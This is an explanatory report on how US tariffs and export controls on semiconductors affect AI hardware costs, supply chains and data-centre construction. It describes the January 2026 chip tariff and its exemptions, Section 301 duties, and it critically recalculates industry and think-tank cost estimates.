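# How tariffs and export controls on semiconductors affect AI development costs, supply chains and competition

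## How AI chips reach a data centre, and where governments intervene

Tariffs and export controls are the two main ways governments intervene when artificial intelligence (AI) hardware crosses a border. A tariff is a tax on imported goods, charged on semiconductor chips as a percentage of their value. An export control bars firms from sending an item to certain places or buyers without a government licence. The United States uses both, taxing some imported chips and restricting sales of the most powerful chips to China. Either measure can change how much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) a developer can get and at what price.

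*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of an AI model's work reduces to multiplying matrices and vectors. AI needs specialised chips because an ordinary processor cannot do nearly as many of these multiplications at once as a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first built for video games and other graphics. The term AI accelerator, or AI chip, covers any processor for this kind of arithmetic, including Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

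### Why developers need compute

Training, the best-known use of compute, involves feeding a model huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that the final training run, which produces the released model, took only a small share of spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At OpenAI, most research compute in 2024 went to experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. Frontier developers, which train the most capable models of the day, have many plausible directions to test and few other companies to learn from. Companies further behind can see what worked for the leaders and avoid much of that spending.

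Serving users takes compute too, because a chatbot has to run its model to produce each answer. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and about $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, together roughly 70% of its estimated $9.7 billion in expenses. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

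A developer short of chips therefore has to run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes this handicap for many Chinese developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Developers with little compute try to compensate by using it more efficiently, with some success.

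### From a design to a finished chip

Most AI chips are designed in the United States. Nvidia leads the market by a wide margin, and investors valued it at $4.5 trillion in early 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that GPUs from AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but not by enough to shift the market much. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Of these companies, only Intel runs its own chip factories. The rest send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

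Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the market for pure foundries at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure includes simpler chips, so it understates TSMC's share of production on the most advanced processes. Competitors Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all depend on TSMC's factories.

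TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines coat it with light-sensitive chemicals and project a pattern of light onto it. After many rounds of this, the wafer holds the transistors and wiring of dozens of chips. Each separate piece of patterned silicon is called a die.

The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that produce it. Inside each machine, a laser strikes droplets of tin, creating a plasma that emits the light. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that less than 1% of the energy from the source reaches the wafer and that early machines cost over $100 million each. In Japan, Tokyo Electron sells the equipment that coats wafers before exposure and develops them afterwards, while Nikon and Canon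 make lithography machines for less advanced chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments can therefore restrict chipmaking in other countries by controlling tool exports, and both limit what their toolmakers may sell to China.

AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. Only three companies make HBM in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung, also of South Korea, took 33%, and Micron of the United States took 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Although Micron is American, its HBM comes from Taiwan and Japan.

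TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), sets the processor die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC sends every chip from its US factories to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*, so even its American-made chips depend on Asia. The trip from Phoenix is some 7,000 miles. Intel runs advanced packaging at scale in New Mexico, but mainly for its own products.

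The step that limits AI chip production has changed from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports a packaging shortage from late 2024 to early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the tighter limit. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. Processor wafers were easier to get in 2024 and 2025, because AI chips used only about 11% of advanced wafer capacity and their designers could outbid phone and PC makers for more.

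The memory shortage is reflected in costs. The four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, memory made up roughly two-thirds of their component spending. Supply is also slow to adjust. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. New factories take years to build.

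### From the chip to the data centre

Data centres buy AI chips already installed in servers. Contract manufacturers mount the chips on boards with ordinary processors, networking parts and power supplies, build the boards into servers, and stack the servers in racks. The largest of these manufacturers, Taiwan's Foxconn, wants to build half of the world's AI servers (Udinmwen, 2026, *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market*).

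Much of this work happens in Taiwan and much of it in Mexico, especially in the western state of Jalisco, where Foxconn assembles racks for Nvidia's chips. A Mexican official told the news agency AFP that demand there has been so strong that another manufacturer, Flex, turned its car parks into production space (eNCA, *AI boom lifts Mexico tech exports, complicating Trump trade goals*, 2026). Between January and April 2026, Mexico sold the United States over $50 billion of computer equipment, three times as much as a year earlier. Computers have overtaken cars as Mexico's largest export to the United States.

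For 2025, CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* counts about $80 billion of servers from Mexico and $86 billion from Taiwan. Most of the chips that the United States imports arrive this way, inside something else. CSIS infers that the country imports about 15% of the world's chips, yet trade statistics record only about 3%. The missing four-fifths enter as parts of other products, and customs officers count them as servers, phones or cars. Of the GPUs that entered in 2025, servers carried roughly 72% by value. (The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology firms, supported the study. That is a reason for care with its cost forecasts, less so with its trade counts.)

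A tariff on bare chips alone would miss most imported chips and give companies a reason to have their servers assembled abroad. Extending it to everything with a chip inside would cover those chips, along with a large part of all consumer electronics.

Servers are only part of what a data centre imports. In *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a language model to sort more than 18,000 product codes by their relevance to AI. Waugh found that the relevant goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025 and had grown by 73% since 2023, while other imports had grown by 3%. Computing hardware was about half of the total, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), and the rest was electrical, networking and cooling equipment. Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter. Waugh believes that some of the goods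 cross the Mexican border several times before they are finished, according to Horwich's *Much more than microchips* (2026).

After so many border crossings, a server's origin is not obvious. Trade agreements determine it through rules of origin, which set how much of a product's manufacturing must take place in the member countries. The United States has reportedly pressed Mexico to tighten those rules for AI hardware to limit parts from outside North America, particularly China. By mid-September 2026, Mexico had begun consulting Taiwanese server makers about this, according to supply-chain sources cited in *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus* (Lee, 2026).

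When the racks arrive, the operator bolts them into place and connects them to one another, to power and to cooling. An advanced site can draw 200 megawatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a traditional data centre. Developers on other continents can then rent the chips over a network, and this trade does not pass through customs.

### Taxing imports and limiting exports

American tariffs on chips rest mainly on two laws. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax or restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to be a threat to national security. The department opened a Section 232 investigation into semiconductors in April 2025, which also covers chipmaking machines and products that contain chips. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs in response to another country's unfair trade practices, and these apply only to that country's goods.

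The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls. It decides which items need a licence for which destinations, and grants or refuses those licences. Its rules cover many chips that never enter the United States, because their makers rely on American technology.

A tariff raises the price of imported chips, which reduces how many buyers want, whereas an export control limits the number available, which raises the price if buyers want more than the limit allows. In an invented example, buyers in one country import 100,000 AI chips a year at $30,000 each. The seller will supply any number at that price, and each $1,000 increase in price reduces the number buyers want by 2,000. In one case, the buyers' government charges a 25% tariff. In the other, the seller's government licenses only 85,000 chips. The lower half of the table repeats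 the exercise after an AI boom has made buyers want 40,000 more chips at any given price.

| | No measure | 25% tariff | Limit of 85,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the boom** | | | |
| Price to the buyer | $30,000 | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Chips sold | 100,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| Seller receives | $3.00bn | $2.55bn | $3.19bn |
| Treasury receives | nothing | $0.64bn | nothing |
| **After the boom** | | | |
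| Price to the buyer | $30,000 | $37,500 | $57,500 |
| Chips sold | 140,000 | 125,000 | 85,000 |
| Seller receives | $4.20bn | $3.75bn | $4.89bn |
| Treasury receives | nothing | $0.94bn | nothing |

Before the boom, the tariff and the export limit had the same effect on buyers, with chips costing $37,500 each and 15,000 going unsold. Under the tariff, the extra $7,500 per chip goes to the importing country's treasury, while under the limit it goes to whoever has a chip to sell, which may be the licensed manufacturer but may equally be a reseller or a smuggler. The exporting government gets nothing unless it charges for the licence.

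In the boom, buyers under the tariff take 40,000 more chips at the same price as before, while buyers under the limit get no more chips and the price rises to $57,500. Demand for AI chips has grown very fast, so the lower half of the table is the better guide to the present. It also suggests why a government that wants to hold back a rival's AI would choose a limit over a tax, since a rich enough buyer can pay the tax.

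The example is favourable to the seller because it assumes a mild limit, which raises the seller's income. A complete ban would end its sales in that market.

The assumption that the seller will supply any number of chips at $30,000 also affects who bears the tariff. Suppose instead that factories can make exactly 100,000 chips and have no other customers. Buyers will still pay only $30,000 per chip for that many, so the seller must cut its price to $24,000, and the 25% tariff adds the other $6,000. The seller then bears the whole tax. Real chip makers fall between these two cases because they cannot expand production quickly but can ship to other countries.

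A limit on one group of buyers can also free supply for another, as in the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to customers in China. New American export controls then effectively closed that market. American chip designers were increasing their orders at the same time, and Epoch AI estimates that four of them were taking nearly all the world's HBM by the second half of 2025.

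## What US tariffs on AI chips and servers cover

As of early December 2026, the United States has one tariff aimed specifically at AI chips, a 25% duty that President Donald Trump imposed in January under Section 232. It covers only hardware built around two chip models, and importers owe nothing on those chips if they go into a large American data centre. Trump has since threatened a much broader chip tariff but has not imposed one.

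### The 2025 tariffs and the Supreme Court

In 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on most goods from most countries. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists a baseline tariff of 10% on all trading partners, up to 25% on goods from Canada and Mexico, and up to 145% on certain Chinese goods. Most AI hardware was exempt from the baseline tariff. Trump's order of 2 April 2025 excluded semiconductors, and his memorandum nine days later extended the exemption to computers, servers and their parts.

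The administration was handling industries it considered strategic separately, under Section 232. Trump exempted goods from the new country-by-country tariffs whenever he issued a Section 232 order covering them, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in two cases that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump*, 2026). The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, so a president needs a law that delegates it. The January chip tariff survived because it was imposed under Section 232, which does delegate that power. Chips and servers had mostly been exempt from the IEEPA tariffs, so the ruling changed less for AI hardware than for other goods.

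The administration then rebuilt its general tariffs under other laws. It first imposed a temporary 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, due to expire on 24 July 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors*. In May, JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026) reported that the Court of International Trade had declared that tariff unlawful too. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) turned to Section 301 for longer-lasting tariffs.

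### Which products the January tariff catches

Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on 14 January 2026, and the tariff took effect the next day. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), is based on a Commerce Department finding that dependence on foreign chips threatens national security. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

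The 25% tariff applies to a product only if it falls under one of three customs codes, contains a chip within set performance limits, and is not for an exempt use. The codes are 8471.50 (processing units, which include servers), 8471.80 (other computer units) and 8473.30 (computer parts and accessories, such as circuit boards). Bare integrated circuits normally enter under heading 8542, which is not one of the three. The tariff therefore covers AI chips imported on boards or in servers, as most are.

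The performance limits use two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) captures a chip's speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. Nvidia advertises about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its H200. That figure already counts both operations, so the H200's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits because the chip does twice as many operations per second at half the bit length. Chip makers often advertise double the speed for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip many zeros, but the rule ignores those figures.

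The other measure is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory, including HBM. A product is covered if its chip has either of these combinations:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s)
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

Applied to the makers' published specifications, the limits give these results:

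| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | No, too little bandwidth |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No, too fast on both |

The tariff on advanced chips does not cover the most advanced ones. White & Case attribute this to the tariff's apparent purpose, which is to collect 25% on H200 and MI325X chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way to buyers in China. Two other rules are consistent with that purpose. Importers who re-export goods can often reclaim the duty, a refund called drawback, but Trump ruled it out for this tariff. Importers also cannot avoid the tariff by building the chips into other products inside a foreign trade zone, an area where companies can process imports before paying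 duty, because customs officers fix the classification when the goods enter the zone.

### How the tariff combines with others

Goods subject to the 25% tariff are exempt from other Section 232 tariffs, such as those on steel, aluminium and copper. Trump also exempted them from most of the 2025 emergency tariffs, although White & Case note that a 10% emergency tariff on Chinese goods still applied in addition to the 25%. The Supreme Court removed the legal basis for that 10% tariff five weeks later.

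Ordinary customs duties and penalties for unfairly priced or subsidised goods apply on top of the 25% tariff. Free trade agreements give no relief from the tariff, so an importer can owe as much on a server full of H200s from Mexico as on one from Taiwan.

### The exemptions

The proclamation lists seven exempt uses, all of them in the United States:

| Use | Detail in the annex |
|---|---|
| Data centres | More than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load dedicated to AI |
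| Repairs or replacements | Work performed in the United States |
| Research and development | Includes applied research, prototypes and new processes |
| Startups | Must qualify as an "emerging growth company" |
| Consumer electronics outside data centres | Gaming, personal computers, workstations, professional graphics and cars |
| Civil industry outside data centres | Includes factory robots and industrial machinery |
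| Public sector | No further definition |

The commerce secretary can add other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain. The term "emerging growth company" comes from securities law and covers firms with annual revenue of up to roughly $1.2 billion, so a "startup" here can be a large business.

The data-centre exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 MW of *new* load for AI training, inference (running a trained model), simulation or synthetic data generation. A new 200 MW AI campus qualifies, but a 40 MW site does not, and an operator that installs H200s in an existing building without adding much power demand may not either. Such operators would have to claim another exemption, perhaps for research or replacements. White & Case consider the tariff unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the US, which is right for the largest buyers but less certain for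 mid-sized ones.

Importers claim an exemption by declaring the matching customs code. White & Case found no instructions on how to prove the claim, but customs officers require records of actual use under similar rules for farm machinery.

In a hypothetical example, a large, established cloud company imports a $300,000 server from Taiwan with eight H200s to run chatbots for paying customers at a 40 MW data centre. The server falls under a listed code, its chips are within the limits, and no exemption applies. The company owes a tariff of $75,000, which is 25% of the value of the whole server, including the case and power supply. If the same server goes to a new 150 MW AI data centre, the company owes nothing. If the server had B200s instead, the company would owe nothing at either site because those chips fall outside the limits.

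### How much hardware has paid

Almost none of the servers arriving in the first half of 2026 paid the tariff. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, put imports of computer processing units in those six months at $143.2 billion and reported for the trade newspaper DIGITIMES that they entered "without meaningfully paying" the new duty. ("Processing units" is the customs term for machines such as servers, not for individual processors.)

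Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption, but the performance limits must also account for much of the total. Importers owe no tariff on servers without AI chips or on servers with B200s, whatever their use. Ending the exemption would therefore raise little money unless Trump also widened the limits. Forecasts of heavy costs from ending it, such as the trade-association study described in The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026), are based on a much broader tariff than the present one, with the 25% applied to all imported data-centre computing equipment.

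### The planned second phase

Trump has planned a broader tariff from the start. Under the proclamation, the United States would negotiate with its trading partners, then place a "significant" tariff on semiconductors in general, possibly including chipmaking machines and products that contain chips. An offset programme would lower the tariff for companies that invest in American chip production. Talks with Taiwan have already produced terms on Section 232 tariffs, in an investment memorandum that took effect in May (Federal Register, 2026).

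The proclamation also required the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to update the president by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The Next Web reported on 27 August that the department had published nothing. Lutnick may have met the deadline, since the proclamation required him to report only to the president, but the lack of a public update left companies planning data centres without knowing how long the exemption would last.

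The same day, Politico reported on a possible tariff design, citing eight unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, officials were considering duties on finished products, including data-centre servers, and had indicated privately that the January exemptions might not carry over. Lutnick favoured letting each company import a set volume of chips duty-free, in proportion to the production it had committed to in the United States. At a one-to-one ratio, a company that committed to making a million chips in the country could import another million duty-free. Officials were also discussing a phase-in period and, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), separate rates and quotas for individual countries.

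Lutnick confirmed the principle on CNBC on 2 September, saying, "If you build in America, we will give you tariff relief." He cited the administration's deals with drug companies as the model but did not say whose factories would count. If the quota were based on production, Nvidia and other chip designers that own no factories could depend on TSMC's allowance, unless the rules gave them credit for the factory capacity they book.

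None of this had become law by early December. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that, after a groundbreaking ceremony at TSMC's Arizona site on 4 December, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. He gave no rate for chips. The January tariff and its exemptions remained in force.

### The Section 301 tariffs

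The administration has used Section 301 to replace much of what the Supreme Court struck down. On 24 July 2026 it imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies for failing to ban goods made with forced labour or to enforce such a ban (Hsiao, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*, 2026). Taiwan's rate is 10%. Researchers at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research expected little effect on the island's chip industry (TechNews, *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限*, 2026).

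A larger set of tariffs may follow. In March USTR opened investigations into whether 16 economies had built more factory capacity than demand justified. Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026) describes them as an alternative way to pursue the aims of the 2025 tariffs. On 25 November USTR (2026) ruled against 14 of the 16 and proposed a maximum tariff for each.

Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists the ceilings as 35% for Vietnam, 25% for India, 20% for China and Singapore, 18% for Malaysia, Thailand and three others, and 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and the European Union. Lee instead gives up to 25% for South Korea, subject to exemptions and existing trade commitments. USTR accounted for its existing Section 301 duties, so the new rates would not simply be added to them. Mexico, one of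 the two main sources of American server imports, was among the 16 economies but has no finding yet.

Chips and much computer equipment appear to be exempt from these tariffs. 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper ETNews (*반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*) that USTR's notice leaves out goods covered by Section 232, naming semiconductors along with steel, aluminium, copper, cars and patented medicines. An annex also leaves out IT devices, whatever their use. USTR's case against South Korea still relies heavily on chips, even though the proposal leaves any duty on them to Section 232. Lee reports that USTR called the country's memory industry excessively concentrated, with two companies holding more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM.

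Other data-centre equipment, such as cooling systems and electrical gear, could still face the new duties. The duties have not taken effect, and USTR is taking comments and requests to speak at its hearings until 5 January 2027. China has called overcapacity "a false issue" (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). Gundermann (2026), at CSIS, argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the tariffs would set back American efforts to reduce excess capacity worldwide.

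Chips made in China are subject to separate Section 301 duties, currently 50% according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) added a further tariff that stays at zero until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate not yet announced. These duties matter little for the most powerful AI chips in American data centres, which do not come from China.

### Metal tariffs

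Section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper also raise the cost of a data centre, but they affect the building more than the computers. They cover the metals and many products made from them, so they can apply to the steel frame, the cable and parts of the power and cooling systems. The rule against stacking exempts a server from the metal tariffs only if the 25% chip tariff applies to it. A server or computer part that is exempt from the chip tariff could still be subject to a metal tariff if it is on one of the metal lists. The 100 MW exemption does not cover steel beams or copper wiring, so importers pay the same tariff on them for an AI data centre as for any other building.

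## What a tariff adds to the cost of AI computing

A 25% American tariff on all imported chips and servers would make an AI data centre roughly 8% to 16% more expensive to build, based on inputs from two detailed studies. These figures are projections, because the United States has not yet charged such a broad tariff. The January tariff is narrow and exempts large AI data centres.

Some AI hardware faced tariffs in 2025. Horwich reports that Waugh calculated an effective rate of 4.5% on AI-related imports, compared with 12.1% on other goods, because exemptions covered about 69% of the AI-related ones. On $379 billion of imports, that comes to about $17 billion in tariffs. Apricitas estimates in *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* that without the exemption for large computers and their parts, importers would have owed about $8.9 billion more over part of 2025 at the 10% baseline rate,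 or $19.2 billion more at the rates set for each country.

### The formula and its inputs

Three numbers determine how much a tariff adds to the cost of a data centre, provided that the buyer bears the whole tax:

added cost = tariff rate × share of spending on taxed equipment × share of that equipment imported

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and CSIS both start from a 25% tariff but disagree about the other two numbers.

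| | CCIA | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff rate | 25% | 25% |
| Share of spending taxed | 78% (servers, networking and storage) | 54% (the chips inside them) |
| Share imported | 80% | 60% |
| Added cost | 15.6% | 8.1% |

CCIA represents technology firms and supported the CSIS brief, so neither estimate is fully independent of the industry.

The first disagreement is about which value the tariff would apply to. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) counts the full price of the computing equipment, while CSIS counts only the value of the chips. The January tariff applies to the whole value of a server, so CCIA's approach fits a broader tariff of the same kind. CSIS's approach would fit a tariff on chip content alone.

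CSIS assumes that 60% of semiconductors are imported, which is the average for all those the United States consumes, including the ones in cars and appliances. CCIA assumes 80%, the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70% to 90%. The Next Web points out that the 80% is an estimate rather than customs data, and that much of CCIA's result depends on it. Still, 60% looks too low for AI hardware. The United States imports more than 95% of its servers, according to census figures that CCIA cites, and even the AI chips that TSMC makes in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging.

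CCIA's 78% may be somewhat high. It comes from a market survey of 2024 spending, while servers, storage and networking make up 65.5% of the total in the McKinsey figures in the CSIS brief. If 80% of that equipment is imported, a 25% tariff on whole servers adds 13.1% to the cost, which is probably a better central estimate than either 8% or 15.6%.

### Checking the four CSIS scenarios

CSIS applied its inputs to a build-out of $2.7 trillion by 2030, of which chips make up about $1.46 trillion. It considered four designs for the tariff:

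- **Scenario A** taxes all chips and everything that contains them.
- **Scenario B** exempts bare chips but taxes products that contain them.
- **Scenario C** exempts Taiwan.
- **Scenario D** exempts companies that manufacture in the United States or have pledged to.

The brief's best-known figure is the $1.4 trillion that a 100% tariff would add in Scenario A. That is almost as much as the entire chip bill, so the calculation appears to apply the tariff to every chip, even though the brief says only 60% are imported. Applying it only to imported chips would add about $0.9 trillion.

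Scenario C has a similar problem. CSIS subtracts Taiwan's 44.2% share of American logic chips from the 60% imported, leaving 15.8% subject to the tariff, but it raises the chip bill by 31.6%, exactly twice that share. It also uses a chip bill of $1.2 trillion instead of the earlier figure. The table shows each scenario recalculated from the brief's own shares.

| Scenario | Chips taxed | CSIS figure at 100% | Recalculated at 100% | Recalculated at 25% |
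|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all chips and products | 60% | $1,440bn | $875bn | $219bn |
| B: products only | 48% | about 20% below A | $700bn | $175bn |
| C: Taiwan exempt | 15.8% | $379bn | $230bn | $58bn |
| D: investing firms exempt | very few | minimal | minimal | minimal |

The $1.4 trillion figure may be about right for a different tariff, a 100% duty on the full value of the equipment. If 80% of the equipment came from abroad, that duty would add 52% to the cost of the build-out under the formula, or $1.41 trillion.

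The commerce secretary's plan, as reported in Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, is closest to Scenario D. CSIS expects such a tariff to add little to data centres' costs, since Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud companies have committed to manufacturing in the United States. The added cost would depend on the size of any duty-free quotas.

### From a higher cost to a smaller build-out

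CCIA's headline estimate is a loss of about $90 billion a year from data centres that companies would not build. Tariff payments are separate. CCIA assumes $2.25 trillion of construction between 2026 and 2030. If companies changed none of their plans, tariffs at 15.6% of that amount would total $351 billion, or about $70 billion a year.

To estimate how plans would change, CCIA divides the build-out into three groups and assigns each a share of spending that companies would cancel, move abroad or delay beyond 2030.

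| Who is building | Share of build-out | Share of it lost | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms using their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Developers and AI cloud firms, mostly using debt | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Others | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **20%** |

Twenty percent of $2.25 trillion is $450 billion, or $90 billion a year. CCIA based the shares lost on its own judgement, not on a statistical estimate, and more than half of the effect comes from the 40% in the second row. If that figure were 20%, the annual loss would fall to $63 billion.

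CCIA justifies its 40% estimate by arguing that a 15.6% rise in costs would use up the profit on a typical debt-financed project. A simple example partly supports this. Suppose a developer builds a $100 million data centre with $70 million borrowed at 8% and $30 million from investors, and rents it out for five years at a price that earns the investors 15% a year. If a tariff raises the cost to $115.6 million, and the developer borrows the same proportion and charges the same rent, the investors put in $34.7 million and get back only about $31 million. But if the rent also rises by 15.6%, they earn 15% again. Every new American data centre would face the same tax, so rents could well rise while computing is scarce, and CCIA's estimate makes little allowance for this.

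CCIA also overestimates how much GDP is lost when data centres aren't built. It counts the American profit on imported chips as part of the loss, but Nvidia would still earn that profit if a data centre moved to Canada. A project delayed until 2031 would also still add to GDP once it was built.

In October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) doubled the estimate to about $180 billion a year, or 0.56% of GDP. The effective tax was still 15.6%, but CCIA had moved the period to 2027–2031 and assumed a larger build-out, with $900 billion of investment at risk. If the share lost is still 20%, planned construction totals about $4.5 trillion over the five years, or $900 billion a year. For comparison, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion worldwide in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

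In its June analysis, CCIA estimated that a lower tariff of 10% would add 6.2% to construction costs and halve the annual loss to $45 billion. Exempting servers while taxing everything else at 25% would reduce the loss further, to about $36 billion.

### Effects on economic growth

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, takes a different route and estimates the effect on the whole economy. The model in ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* has four steps for a 25% tariff:

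1. The average tariff on chips rises from 2.4% to 25%, which raises the price of information and communications technology (ICT) by 22.6%.
2. Buyers cut their purchases by 1.15% for every 1% rise in price. Purchases therefore fall by 26%, or $12.5 billion out of $48.1 billion of chip imports.
3. That reduces the country's stock of ICT equipment, which ITIF puts at $396 billion, by 3.2%.
4. Each 1% of equipment lost reduces GDP by 0.06%, so GDP is 0.19% lower in the first year.

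ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* puts the loss at about $58 billion in the first year and $1.6 trillion over ten years. A 10% tariff would cost 0.06% of GDP in the first year, and a 50% tariff would cost 0.40%.

ITIF's model omits most AI hardware. Its $48.1 billion covers only chips imported on their own, while the processing units Hsiao counted came to almost three times as much in half a year. In this respect, the model's estimate is too low for a tariff that includes servers.

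Other assumptions push the estimate up. Chips are only part of the price of a computer or phone, yet the model raises all ICT prices by the full increase in the chip tariff. The $396 billion of equipment is also derived from the manufacturing sector alone, and if the stock were larger, the same $12.5 billion loss would be a smaller share of it. In the model, each dollar of missing equipment reduces output by more than four dollars within a year, which is hard to believe.

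ITIF also reports that the stock of ICT equipment would shrink by 13.8% in the first year of the tariff. That figure can be reproduced by assuming that 22.8% of the equipment wears out and is replaced only with imported chips. The same calculation gives a fall of 10.7% without the tariff, so the tariff accounts for only 3.1 percentage points of the decline.

Any such estimate depends heavily on the tax base. *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff*, from the think tank American Action Forum, uses a base of $241 billion of imported semiconductors and related components, five times ITIF's, and estimates that a straight 25% tariff would cost $31 billion a year. Allowing for trade deals and exemptions lowers its estimate to between $4 billion and $8 billion. The paper assumes that goods complying with the North American trade agreement enter duty-free, an exemption the January tariff does not include.

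### Who would bear the tax

Most studies of the 2025 tariffs found that foreign sellers absorbed little of the cost. Gopinath and Neiman calculated that American buyers bore 94% of the cost, according to UChicago News' *Who's really paying for the Trump administration tariffs?*. Amiti and colleagues also put the buyers' share at 94% for the first eight months of 2025, falling to 86% by November, according to ITIF (2026).

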